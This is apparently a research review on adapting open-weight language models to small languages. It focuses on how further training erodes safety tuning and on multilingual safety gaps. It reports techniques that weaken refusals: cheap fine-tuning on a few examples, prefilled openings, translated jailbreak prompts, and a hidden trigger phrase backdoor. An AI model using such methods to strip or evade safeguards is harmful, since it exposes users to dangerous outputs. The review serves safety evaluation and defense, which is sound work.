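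Chip controls could have a slower effect. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Developers could still use weights that are already public. But adapting an existing model is attractive partly because better ones keep being released, and slower releases would weaken that advantage unless Google, NVIDIA, Mistral or the European consortia filled the gap.

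### What data protection law did to small firms' suppliers

No study has measured the AI Act's effect on the choice between building and adapting. The nearest causal evidence concerns an earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023) tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after enforcement began, their use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022) found a similar pattern on about 110,000 websites, including some that served mainly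 people outside the EU.

A law meant to restrict the use of personal data thus strengthened the largest companies that use such data, at least for a time. The claim about small languages is that regulation similarly strengthens Google and Meta as suppliers of models. In both cases, fixed costs weigh more on small suppliers, and customers may see a well-known company as the safer choice.

The analogy is loose, however. Website owners were choosing between suppliers and could remove one by deleting a few lines of code, whereas a language-technology firm is choosing between building a model and adapting someone else's, and the costs differ by more than a million euros. The GDPR also made website owners answerable for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, which gave them a strong reason to drop obscure suppliers. The AI Act's duties on models give a firm no comparable reason to avoid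 adapting a small developer's model, unless that developer has excluded the European market. Johnson and colleagues also found that much of the change was temporary, with total supplier use and concentration back at their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates how strongly firms respond to higher costs by comparing European and American customers of a large cloud-computing company. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms, which the paper equates with a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. Article 53 would add about €50,000, or 3 percent, to the €1.65 million that a ten-person firm might spend on building a model. If developers responded in the same proportion,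 they would build about 4 percent less, or about a third of one model across the eight built releases in the table. This is only a rough guide to the size of effect to look for, because it is harder to build a little less of a model than to store a little less data.

The GDPR evidence applies more directly to the choice between starting models. If small firms again prefer suppliers that look safe, a Latvian developer may choose Gemma over TildeOpen because Google has many more lawyers than Tilde, even where Tilde's model writes better Latvian. The AI Act could then leave a European builder with fewer users without changing anyone's decision to build. Jupiter-N is a single example of the opposite, where compliance led the developer to choose the model with the most open data.

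## How further training weakens safety tuning

The effect of adapting a foreign model on its refusals depends largely on which version the developer downloads. Original developers often publish both a base model, with little or no safety tuning, and an instruction-tuned one. A developer who starts from the base model has to train it to refuse harmful requests, while the instruction-tuned model already does so, though further training can damage this behavior.

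### Starting from a base model

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Each version received 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Llama 2 fulfilled 68.6 percent of the requests in its base version and 0 percent in its tuned version. Gemma fulfilled 85.4 percent and 2.1 percent, respectively.

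Base models seldom start a refusal, but they can continue one because their pre-training text contains many refusals. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, the rates fell to 2.1 percent for Llama 2 and 1.0 percent for Gemma.

If a developer trains a base model on Latvian text and then on ordinary Latvian questions and answers, the model learns to follow instructions, but nothing in its training teaches it to refuse any. Tran and colleagues trained an Irish model this way, so any tendency to refuse had to come from the final instruction tuning.

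Supplying refusals takes far less data than teaching a language. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-tuned the Llama 2 base model on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that look dangerous, included so that the model would not learn to refuse too much. A developer working in a small language would have to write or translate such a set. If it later trained the model for another purpose, it would risk weakening the safety tuning, just as a developer who started from a tuned model would.

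### Why the training objective does not protect refusals

Fine-tuning uses pairs of requests and wanted answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out the standard objective, which in slightly simplified form is to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ)

where uᵢ is a request, aᵢ the wanted answer and θ the model's parameters. Training starts from the values of θ that the original developer left and changes them until the wanted answers become more probable. If the examples are about Latvian grammar, the sum contains only terms about Latvian grammar. The probability that the model refuses to help with a weapon appears nowhere in it, so an update that halves this probability costs nothing. Continued pre-training has the same gap, since it applies the same formula to every token of running text.

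The missing term explains why refusals can change, but they could in principle change for the better. Let L_safe be the same kind of loss for refusals, low when the model reliably declines harmful requests. After a small training step of size η, it changes by about

ΔL_safe ≈ −η (∇L_safe · ∇L)

The gradients of the grammar loss and the refusal loss show which parameter changes would raise each loss fastest. Learning grammar also strengthens refusals if the two gradients point in similar directions. If they point in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict, each step that improves the grammar makes refusals less likely.

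The approximation holds only for small steps. A well-tuned model is near a minimum of L_safe, so a large enough step in almost any direction raises L_safe. Further training can therefore weaken refusals even when the gradients don't conflict, and how quickly it does so depends on how steeply L_safe rises around the minimum.

### Experiments with harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can weaken safety tuning even when the data contains nothing harmful. They trained the tuned version of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions and answers, for one pass with the officially recommended settings. The harmful-response rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through the company's API, it rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, raised the rate to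 12.1 percent for Llama and 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates count only answers that GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the most harmful on a five-point scale, so they leave out milder failures.

Safety tuning weakened more in both models on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. A developer who tries a few dangerous questions after training can easily miss the damage by picking subjects on which the model still refuses.

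Newer models are no safer in this respect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of two newer models on 100 Alpaca examples, repeating the set five times. The share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. General knowledge suffered less. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 for Llama and from 74.3 to 69.7 for Qwen. A team that tested Qwen only for knowledge would have seen a modest decline and missed the collapse in refusals.

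This training takes very little computing. If an example averages 200 tokens, the whole run covers 100,000 tokens, compared with roughly 15 trillion in Llama 3's pre-training. A developer would have to do about 50 million times as much training to cross the AI Act's one-third threshold.

The table shows that the harmful-response rate does not always rise this much. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a training method that uses less compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones.

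| Study | Tuned model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca, general instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 1.1 7B | Dialogue summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
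| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation for this fragility is that safety tuning changes mainly how an answer begins. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, the tuned Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

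P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Safety tuning can make harmful answers rare by reducing only the chance that a model begins one, not the chance that it continues. If a tuned model begins a harmful answer 1 percent of the time and then continues 90 percent of the time, its overall rate is 0.9 percent. If further training raises the chance of a harmful opening to 50 percent, the overall rate rises to 45 percent, even though the model is no more likely than before to continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

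Training on harmless data could easily weaken safety tuning. Most answers in the Alpaca dataset start the task immediately, so training on each one makes the model more likely to begin by complying. This tendency may extend to requests that the model used to decline.

The measurements fit this account well. On harmful answers, the predictions of the tuned and base models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers started the tuned Llama 2's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful response, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1 percent of the time. They also trained it on 100 harmful examples. Its predictions for the opening tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six updates.

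The best evidence that safety tuning depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response comes from an experiment in "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep". After training on harmful examples with the ordinary objective, the model gave harmful responses 88.9 percent of the time. The rate was 4.6 percent when the objective kept the first five tokens close to the original safety-tuned model's predictions and let later tokens change much more freely.

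Safety tuning can be made deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of safety training with DPO, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as DPO did between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. A developer adapting a model benefits only if the original developer used such a method, and often cannot find out whether that happened.

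### Are refusals forgotten or overridden?

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, the same effect that made the Irish adaptation lose some of its English. In their view, safety is a task the model learned earlier, and updates for the new task overwrite the weights that carry it. They trained their safety-tuned Llama 2 on three harmless tasks and averaged its harmful-response rate over three sets of requests. The rate was 66.0 percent after training on school mathematics, 46.4 percent after Python programming and 6.2 percent after classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

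They found that mixing old safety examples into the new training kept the rate near zero. This supports the forgetting account only weakly, because training on refusals again should help whatever the cause. Elastic weight consolidation, another of their methods, tests the account more directly. It estimates how much each weight matters for refusals and penalises changes to the important ones. It worked after training on film reviews (1.6 percent) and fairly well after programming (8.7 percent), but the rate was still 44.8 percent after mathematics. Either the method identifies the important weights poorly or overwriting is only part of the cause.

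Guo and colleagues argue that training on harmless examples overrides a model's tendency to refuse without erasing it. They measured the signals for refusal and compliance at each layer as the model generated its first word. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher.

Two of their other results are less persuasive than they look. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. But that layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so copying it would restore refusal wherever the damage was. They also found that starting the answer with an apology cut the harmful-response rate, from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one version of Llama, and took this as a sign that knowledge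 of what to refuse had survived. But the same opening also works on base models without safety tuning, as the 2024 experiments showed. The speed of recovery is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn refusal from scratch.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) also concludes that generic forgetting cannot adequately explain the loss. However, it found that harmful requests activated Llama 3.1 8B's internal patterns for refusal less and less as the model trained on ten harmful examples. This would mean the refusal signal itself fades, whereas Guo and colleagues found it largely intact. The training data may explain the difference, since harmful examples directly contradict refusals and harmless ones do not.

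For a developer adapting a model, the dispute is partly about money. Restoring refusals should be cheap if further training has only overridden them, but would require new safety tuning if it has erased them.

### A pull back towards pre-training

A model sees trillions of tokens in pre-training and a tiny fraction of that in safety tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance makes a tuned model tend to return to its earlier behaviour when anyone trains it further. They call the tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer one stretches more. In their formula,

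|D_pre| × Δ_pre ≈ |D_safe| × Δ_safe

|D| is the size of each body of data and Δ is how far further training moves the model away from it. If there is a million times as much pre-training text as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens a million times as much.

The derivation treats the model as a program that compresses all its training data together, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for that data. Real developers train in stages, so the ratio is not an exact prediction. The experiments support a looser version of the claim. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster during the unsafe training and then levelled off. The fall was also steeper in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters,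 and in versions of a small model pre-trained on more text.

All these tests of the rebound used data chosen to oppose the earlier training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested for the same effect with harmless data. They sorted the 15,000 Dolly examples by the size of the gradient each one produces, which is roughly how strongly it changes the model's parameters, and trained on 3,000 at a time. The examples with the largest gradients moved Llama 3.1 8B closest to its base model. The distance between the two models' predictions was 0.51, compared with 0.68 after training on examples with mid-sized gradients. The distance from the tuned model rose from 0.06 to 0.14.

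The model moved towards its pre-training behaviour but remained much closer to the tuned model than to the base model. The researchers also checked whether the large gradients point from the tuned parameters towards the base ones. They found modest correlations in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they describe this analysis as preliminary.

The tendency of tuned models to revert towards their pre-trained behaviour would matter a great deal for language adaptation. Continued pre-training adds billions of tokens of ordinary text to pre-training data that is already far larger than the tuning data. If this account is right, the model should become much less likely to refuse harmful requests, but Ji and Bach did not test continued pre-training.

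These explanations are compatible. Refusals may be weakest in the first few tokens, and a model's tendency to revert to its pre-training behavior may explain why updates tend to weaken them.

### When harmful examples get into the data

Developers who adapt models to small languages often have to use whatever instruction data they can get from web forums, volunteers or machine translation, and some of it may be harmful. Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of their harmless training data with harmful requests and answers.

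| New task | Harmless data only | One tenth harmful |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Python programming | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Sorting film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |

Sorting reviews had looked almost safe, so a developer cannot conclude from a clean trial run that the task is harmless. In the mathematics data, most of the damage had already happened at lower harmful shares, and raising the share to 30 percent brought the rate only to 84.8 percent.

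The absolute number of harmful examples probably matters more than their share. In 2023, Qi and colleagues further trained the safety-tuned Llama 2 on only 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3 to 80.0 percent. In a set of 10,000 instructions, 100 harmful examples would make up 1 percent. The harmless examples might dilute their effect, but would also make them hard to spot.

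Filters may miss harmful examples. The same researchers ran three moderation tools from 2023 over their 100 examples, and the tools flagged between 4 and 17 percent of the harmful requests and between 17 and 27 percent of the harmful answers. GPT-4, working from a written policy, flagged every example. The tools are now dated and the examples were in English, so a developer would need to check how well a current filter works in Estonian or Maltese before relying on it.

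Testing the finished model can also fail if someone has planted examples in its training data. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that fulfilled 4.2 percent of harmful requests in an ordinary test and 63.3 percent when the requests included a hidden trigger phrase. A developer who adapts a model using data from strangers has no simple test to rule out such a trigger.

### Several rounds of training

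Several parties may train a model for a small language in turn. For example, a university adapts it to Latvian, a firm trains it on legal documents, and a customer adds its own correspondence. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained the tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless data in successive rounds of LoRA, with 5,000 examples in each of the first three. On their 100-point safety scale, the model fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. Two more rounds, on finance and science, left it at 24.9. Mistral 7B fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the first three subjects. The order of those subjects made little difference, since all six possible orders left Llama 2 between 40.5 and 44.9.

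The score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so a complete loss of refusals could lower it by at most 33 points. It fell 48 points over three rounds, which means that truthfulness or bias must have worsened considerably too, yet the MMLU score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. The starting score is also surprisingly high for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, since it would require a truthfulness score of 74 even with perfect marks for refusals and bias. The downward trend is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

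Bach and colleagues directly measured how often models gave harmful responses while training them in sequence on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The rate averaged 36.7 percent across the four stages for Qwen2.5 7B and 44.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2.1 and 3.2 percent before this training. The rates varied widely from stage to stage, so the damage to safety does not build up as smoothly as the *SafeAnchor* scores suggest.

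Each firm in such a chain may do only a little training and see only a small change from the version it received, but the user gets a model with all the changes combined.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The damage depends heavily on training settings. In the 2023 experiments, higher learning rates (larger steps) and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged in each step) generally led to more harmful responses. This helps explain why 100 Alpaca examples did more damage in 2026 than the full collection did in 2023. In the 2026 work, Guo, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches less than a sixth of the size. They also used different models, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

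More training does not always make a model more harmful. When all of its parameters were trained, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 75.4 percent of the time after 100 examples and 71.2 percent after 5,000. By then its MMLU score had dropped to 28, close to guessing, and a model that weak may give fewer harmful answers because it gives few useful answers of any kind. With LoRA, the harmful answers came later, rising from 2.4 to 44.8 percent for Llama but only from 4.5 to 9.1 percent for Qwen2.5. LoRA is therefore a reasonable choice for a small set of examples, but it protects much less over a long training run.

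Researchers disagree about which data are dangerous. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the explanations into those based on the model and those based on the data, such as how closely the new examples resemble the safety examples. Some earlier work attributed the damage to a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this by choosing 100 examples with as little conflict as possible. Llama's rate still reached 52.7 percent with one selection method and 66.7 percent with another, compared with 76.2 percent for random examples. Avoiding conflict therefore reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

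The format of the answers may matter too. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were often short-answer tasks, such as classification, whereas tuned models tend to write long answers. Qwen2.5 reached 18.4 percent after training on the large-gradient examples, compared with 5.8 percent after training on examples with middling gradients. Yet in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, classifying film reviews, which requires only one-word answers, did the least harm of the three tasks. Perhaps their model learned to answer "positive" or "negative" to everything, including dangerous requests, and the judge counted such replies as safe.

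The results conflict most on school mathematics. Training on the same collection of problems moved Meta's tuned Llama 2 from 1.5 to 3.3 percent in 2024, but left the version tuned by Alssum and colleagues at 66.0 percent. The studies used different judges, test requests and training methods. The most plausible reason for the gap is that Meta's safety tuning was far more extensive than the 10,000 examples Alssum and colleagues used. If so, a small developer that does its own safety tuning on a base model should expect it to wear off more easily than a large company's.

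A good safety score before adaptation is also a poor guide to the score afterwards. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on an extra 256 refusal examples, which cut its harmful-response rate from 6.2 percent to zero. After training on the 100 harmless examples, this version's rate rose to 85.7 percent, higher than that of the model without the extra tuning. A version with 10,000 extra examples did better, at 59.6 percent, but for Qwen2.5 both extra-tuned versions ended up worse than the original.

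Model size is the least explored factor. Ji and colleagues found a stronger rebound in larger models, but they only compared models of up to 7 billion parameters. Bach and colleagues measured less damage in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 (16.6 percent) than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This fits the same pattern, but it could equally reflect the newer model's different training.

Nearly all of these experiments used English data and English test requests, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also involved much less training than a language adaptation, typically on between 100 and a few tens of thousands of examples. The larger Basque adaptation of Llama 3.1, for example, is outside the tested range in language, model size and amount of training text.

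## How adapted models behave in small languages

A model can refuse a dangerous request in English and fulfil the same request in Latvian, even without further training. Original developers do most of their safety tuning in English. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) put the share of other languages in Llama 3's instruction-tuning data at 3 percent. Developers who adapt a model to a small language therefore often start with one whose refusals in that language are already weak.

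### The gap before adaptation

Early tests found large gaps in safety between languages. In 2023 researchers translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text, and GPT-4 fulfilled 79 percent of them, compared with less than 15 percent in widely used languages, according to a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. The higher figure includes every request that worked in at least one of several languages, so it describes a persistent attacker better than an ordinary user. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) also considered ordinary users, who may get a harmful answer just by writing in their own language. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared four models in ten languages and found that ChatGPT did worst on requests whose danger is apparent only to someone with practical common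 sense.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have gaps too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a test of three open-weight models with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9 percent of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9 percent. A smaller test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a narrower gap. One open-weight model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but gave 35 to the same requests in five other languages (9.3 percent of 375). If its true English rate were also 9.3 percent, the chance of no unsafe answers to 75 requests would be less than one in a thousand.

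There is little research on the problem. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that English dominates the field and even other widely used languages get little attention. They favour worst-case scores because a good average across languages can hide a serious failure in one of them.

Governments have jointly tested how models perform across languages once, in February 2025, through the international network of AI safety institutes. The test was the second of three joint exercises listed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which found none later than July 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages with up to 699 prompts, and human annotators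 judged the answers. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly below those in English and stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of them.

Results differed more between languages on some individual tests than on average. On prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. The institutes mostly ran each test once and had few annotators. English and French were the only official EU languages they covered, so a Latvian or Maltese developer can learn little from the exercise.

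Some commercial models are also least safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations, where one model can appear several times with different sampling settings. English had the highest harmful-response rate in 22 of them. Sixteen of those 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, which fulfilled 22.0 percent of harmful requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali does not fully explain the lower rate, since only about 2 percent of Grok's answers showed incomprehension. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Whether a model is less safe in English or in another language therefore depends on how its original developer trained it, and a developer adapting the model has to measure the difference.

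A model's safety may depend more on the language it writes in than on the language it reads. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models received an English request and a web page. Translating only the page did not consistently make the answers more harmful. But when four closed models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3 to 57.4 percent, and about half of the newly harmful answers had been refusals in English. The rise occurred mainly in larger languages, so it may not carry over to small ones. If it does, it matters for adaptation, which aims to make a model write in another language.

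### Controlled experiments with language training

Few researchers have tested models before and after language training. A literature search found six comparisons, and there may be others. Two are controlled experiments, and four compare finished adaptations with their base models or close relatives.

The most detailed study is *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, by Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026). They generated 1,000 harmless English requests and answers and translated them into eight languages, including Danish, Greek and Irish. They used LoRA to train six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time, and then gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language. The table shows harmful-response rates for the smallest models.

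| Model | Training language | English test, before | English test, after | Training-language test, before | Training-language test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | — | — |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | — | — |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
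| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | — | — |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Training in one language clearly affected refusals in another. Hindi examples raised Gemma's English refusal rate more than English examples did. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) had already shown that fine-tuning on harmful examples in a single language weakened safety across languages.

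Testing an adapted model only in English can miss much of the damage to its safety. When Hawkins and colleagues repeated the Portuguese training of Gemma 3 1B with gentler settings, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose only from 30.2 to 36.8 percent in English, but from 17.7 to 42.5 percent in Portuguese. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally refused more English requests after training in another language, but in Portuguese it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests as before.

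After training, Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also complied with fewer ordinary ones. It had probably become worse at answering anything, so the drop does not show that it became safer. As in the English experiments, changes in general knowledge did not predict changes in safety.

The results for small European languages are mixed. Gemma 3 1B became much more compliant with harmful requests after training in Danish or Greek, but not in Irish. Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled more harmful requests in English after training in any of the languages. When it was tested in the language it was trained in, its rate rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. For the two 1-billion-parameter models, the rise was generally larger in languages with more text online. This does not necessarily mean that small languages protect refusals, because a model that writes poor Irish may give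 few usable answers of any kind. Reviewers also found 17 percent of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in the other languages.

In the second controlled experiment, Upadhayay and Behzadan trained safety-tuned models on new languages, including invented ones. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' summary, the models became less safe even though the training data was harmless. An invented language has no existing body of harmful text, so this suggests that learning a new language can itself interfere with refusals. Both experiments tested only fine-tuning, whereas most of the adaptations described earlier used continued pre-training on billions of tokens.

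### Finished models in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Evidence on continued pre-training comes from comparing published models. Lim and colleagues, most of whom work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested models in Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. They built 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts from posts on Singaporean forums, and compared Llama 3 8B with SEA-LION v2.1, which AI Singapore had adapted from it.

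In Indonesia, *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) tested ten models, including Gemma 2 9B and SahabatAI, an Indonesian model based on it.

| Models compared | What the test measured | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and SEA-LION v2.1 | Toxic answers to unsafe Singlish prompts | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 8B and SEA-LION v2.1 | Refusals of unsafe Singlish prompts | 15.6% | 9.3% |
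| Llama 3 8B and SEA-LION v2.1 | Refusals of safe Singlish prompts | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B and SEA-LION v2.1 | Toxic answers on ToxiGen, an English test | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B and SahabatAI | Unsafe answers in formal Indonesian | 5.2% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B and SahabatAI | Unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian | 4.8% | 19.8% |

SEA-LION refused fewer prompts than Llama 3, the model it was adapted from, whether the prompts were safe or unsafe. The drop in refusals of safe prompts is a small benefit, since Llama 3 rarely refused them. Most of the problem in Singlish came from the original model, as Llama 3 gave toxic answers to nearly half of the unsafe Singlish prompts and adaptation raised that share by only 3.5 percentage points.

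In Indonesian, the adapted model, SahabatAI, gave unsafe answers almost four times as often as the original Gemma. SahabatAI did worse in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian, with 26.6 percent unsafe answers in Javanese and 34.8 percent in Sundanese. Azmi and colleagues did not test Gemma in those languages, which it does not officially support. The comparison cannot show which step caused the rise in Indonesian, because SahabatAI's developers did their own instruction tuning as well as continued pre-training. SahabatAI may have lost Google's safety tuning or never had it, depending on which version of Gemma the developers started from.

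Some regional models are safer than others. SeaLLMs v3, made for South-East Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 8.5 percent of the same Indonesian prompts, while Sailor2, another regional model, gave unsafe answers to 36.7 percent.

In *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful Thai prompts and compared several originals with their Thai or South-East Asian adaptations. Adaptation did not consistently make the models safer or less safe. The researchers suspect that the outcome depends on whether developers filter harmful text and add safety examples. They belong to the corporate group that makes Typhoon, one of the Thai model families tested, but the mixed result does not obviously favour it.

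*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for SEA-LION, whose variants gave more safe answers to culturally specific prompts than the models they came from. In a separate test of telling harmful prompts from safe ones, the SEA-LION version of Gemma 3 27B scored 88.5 out of 100 on general prompts in South-East Asian languages, one point above Google's version. AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, co-authored the paper, so an outside test would carry more weight. The later version may also have gained from better data or a safer starting model.

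These comparisons make it hard to defend releasing an adapted model based on the original developer's test results, although they do not support a single estimate of how much safety a model loses when it is adapted.

### Warnings on model cards

At least five of the 17 projects tabulated earlier have published models with a warning instead of giving such results in the model card, the published description of a model. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude is not yet safety-aligned, and Tilde gives a similar notice for TildeOpen. EuroLLM's developers state that their 9-billion-parameter model has not been trained on human preferences and may produce harmful content. Bielik's developers note that its chat model has no moderation mechanisms. AI Singapore has told users of several SEA-LION models to do their own safety tuning.

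The warning is expected for a base model such as Prelude or TildeOpen. It matters more for chat models, which people can use as they are, but someone using one in a Latvian banking app will not see the warning on its model card.

Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 17 projects tested refusals, or in which languages. Yong and colleagues found that few developers report multilingual safety work. Even a section headed "safety" may not cover refusals. *SEA-HELM* (2025) describes a test collection for South-East Asian languages whose safety section began with toxicity detection in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. A model can be good at recognising toxic text, which is what that task measures, and still write it on request.

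### Politics and customs from abroad

A foreign model also reflects political choices made in its home country. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and for the model to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but models released for download can behave the same way. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it compared them with. CAISI is not a neutral party, but anyone can rerun such a test on downloaded weights.

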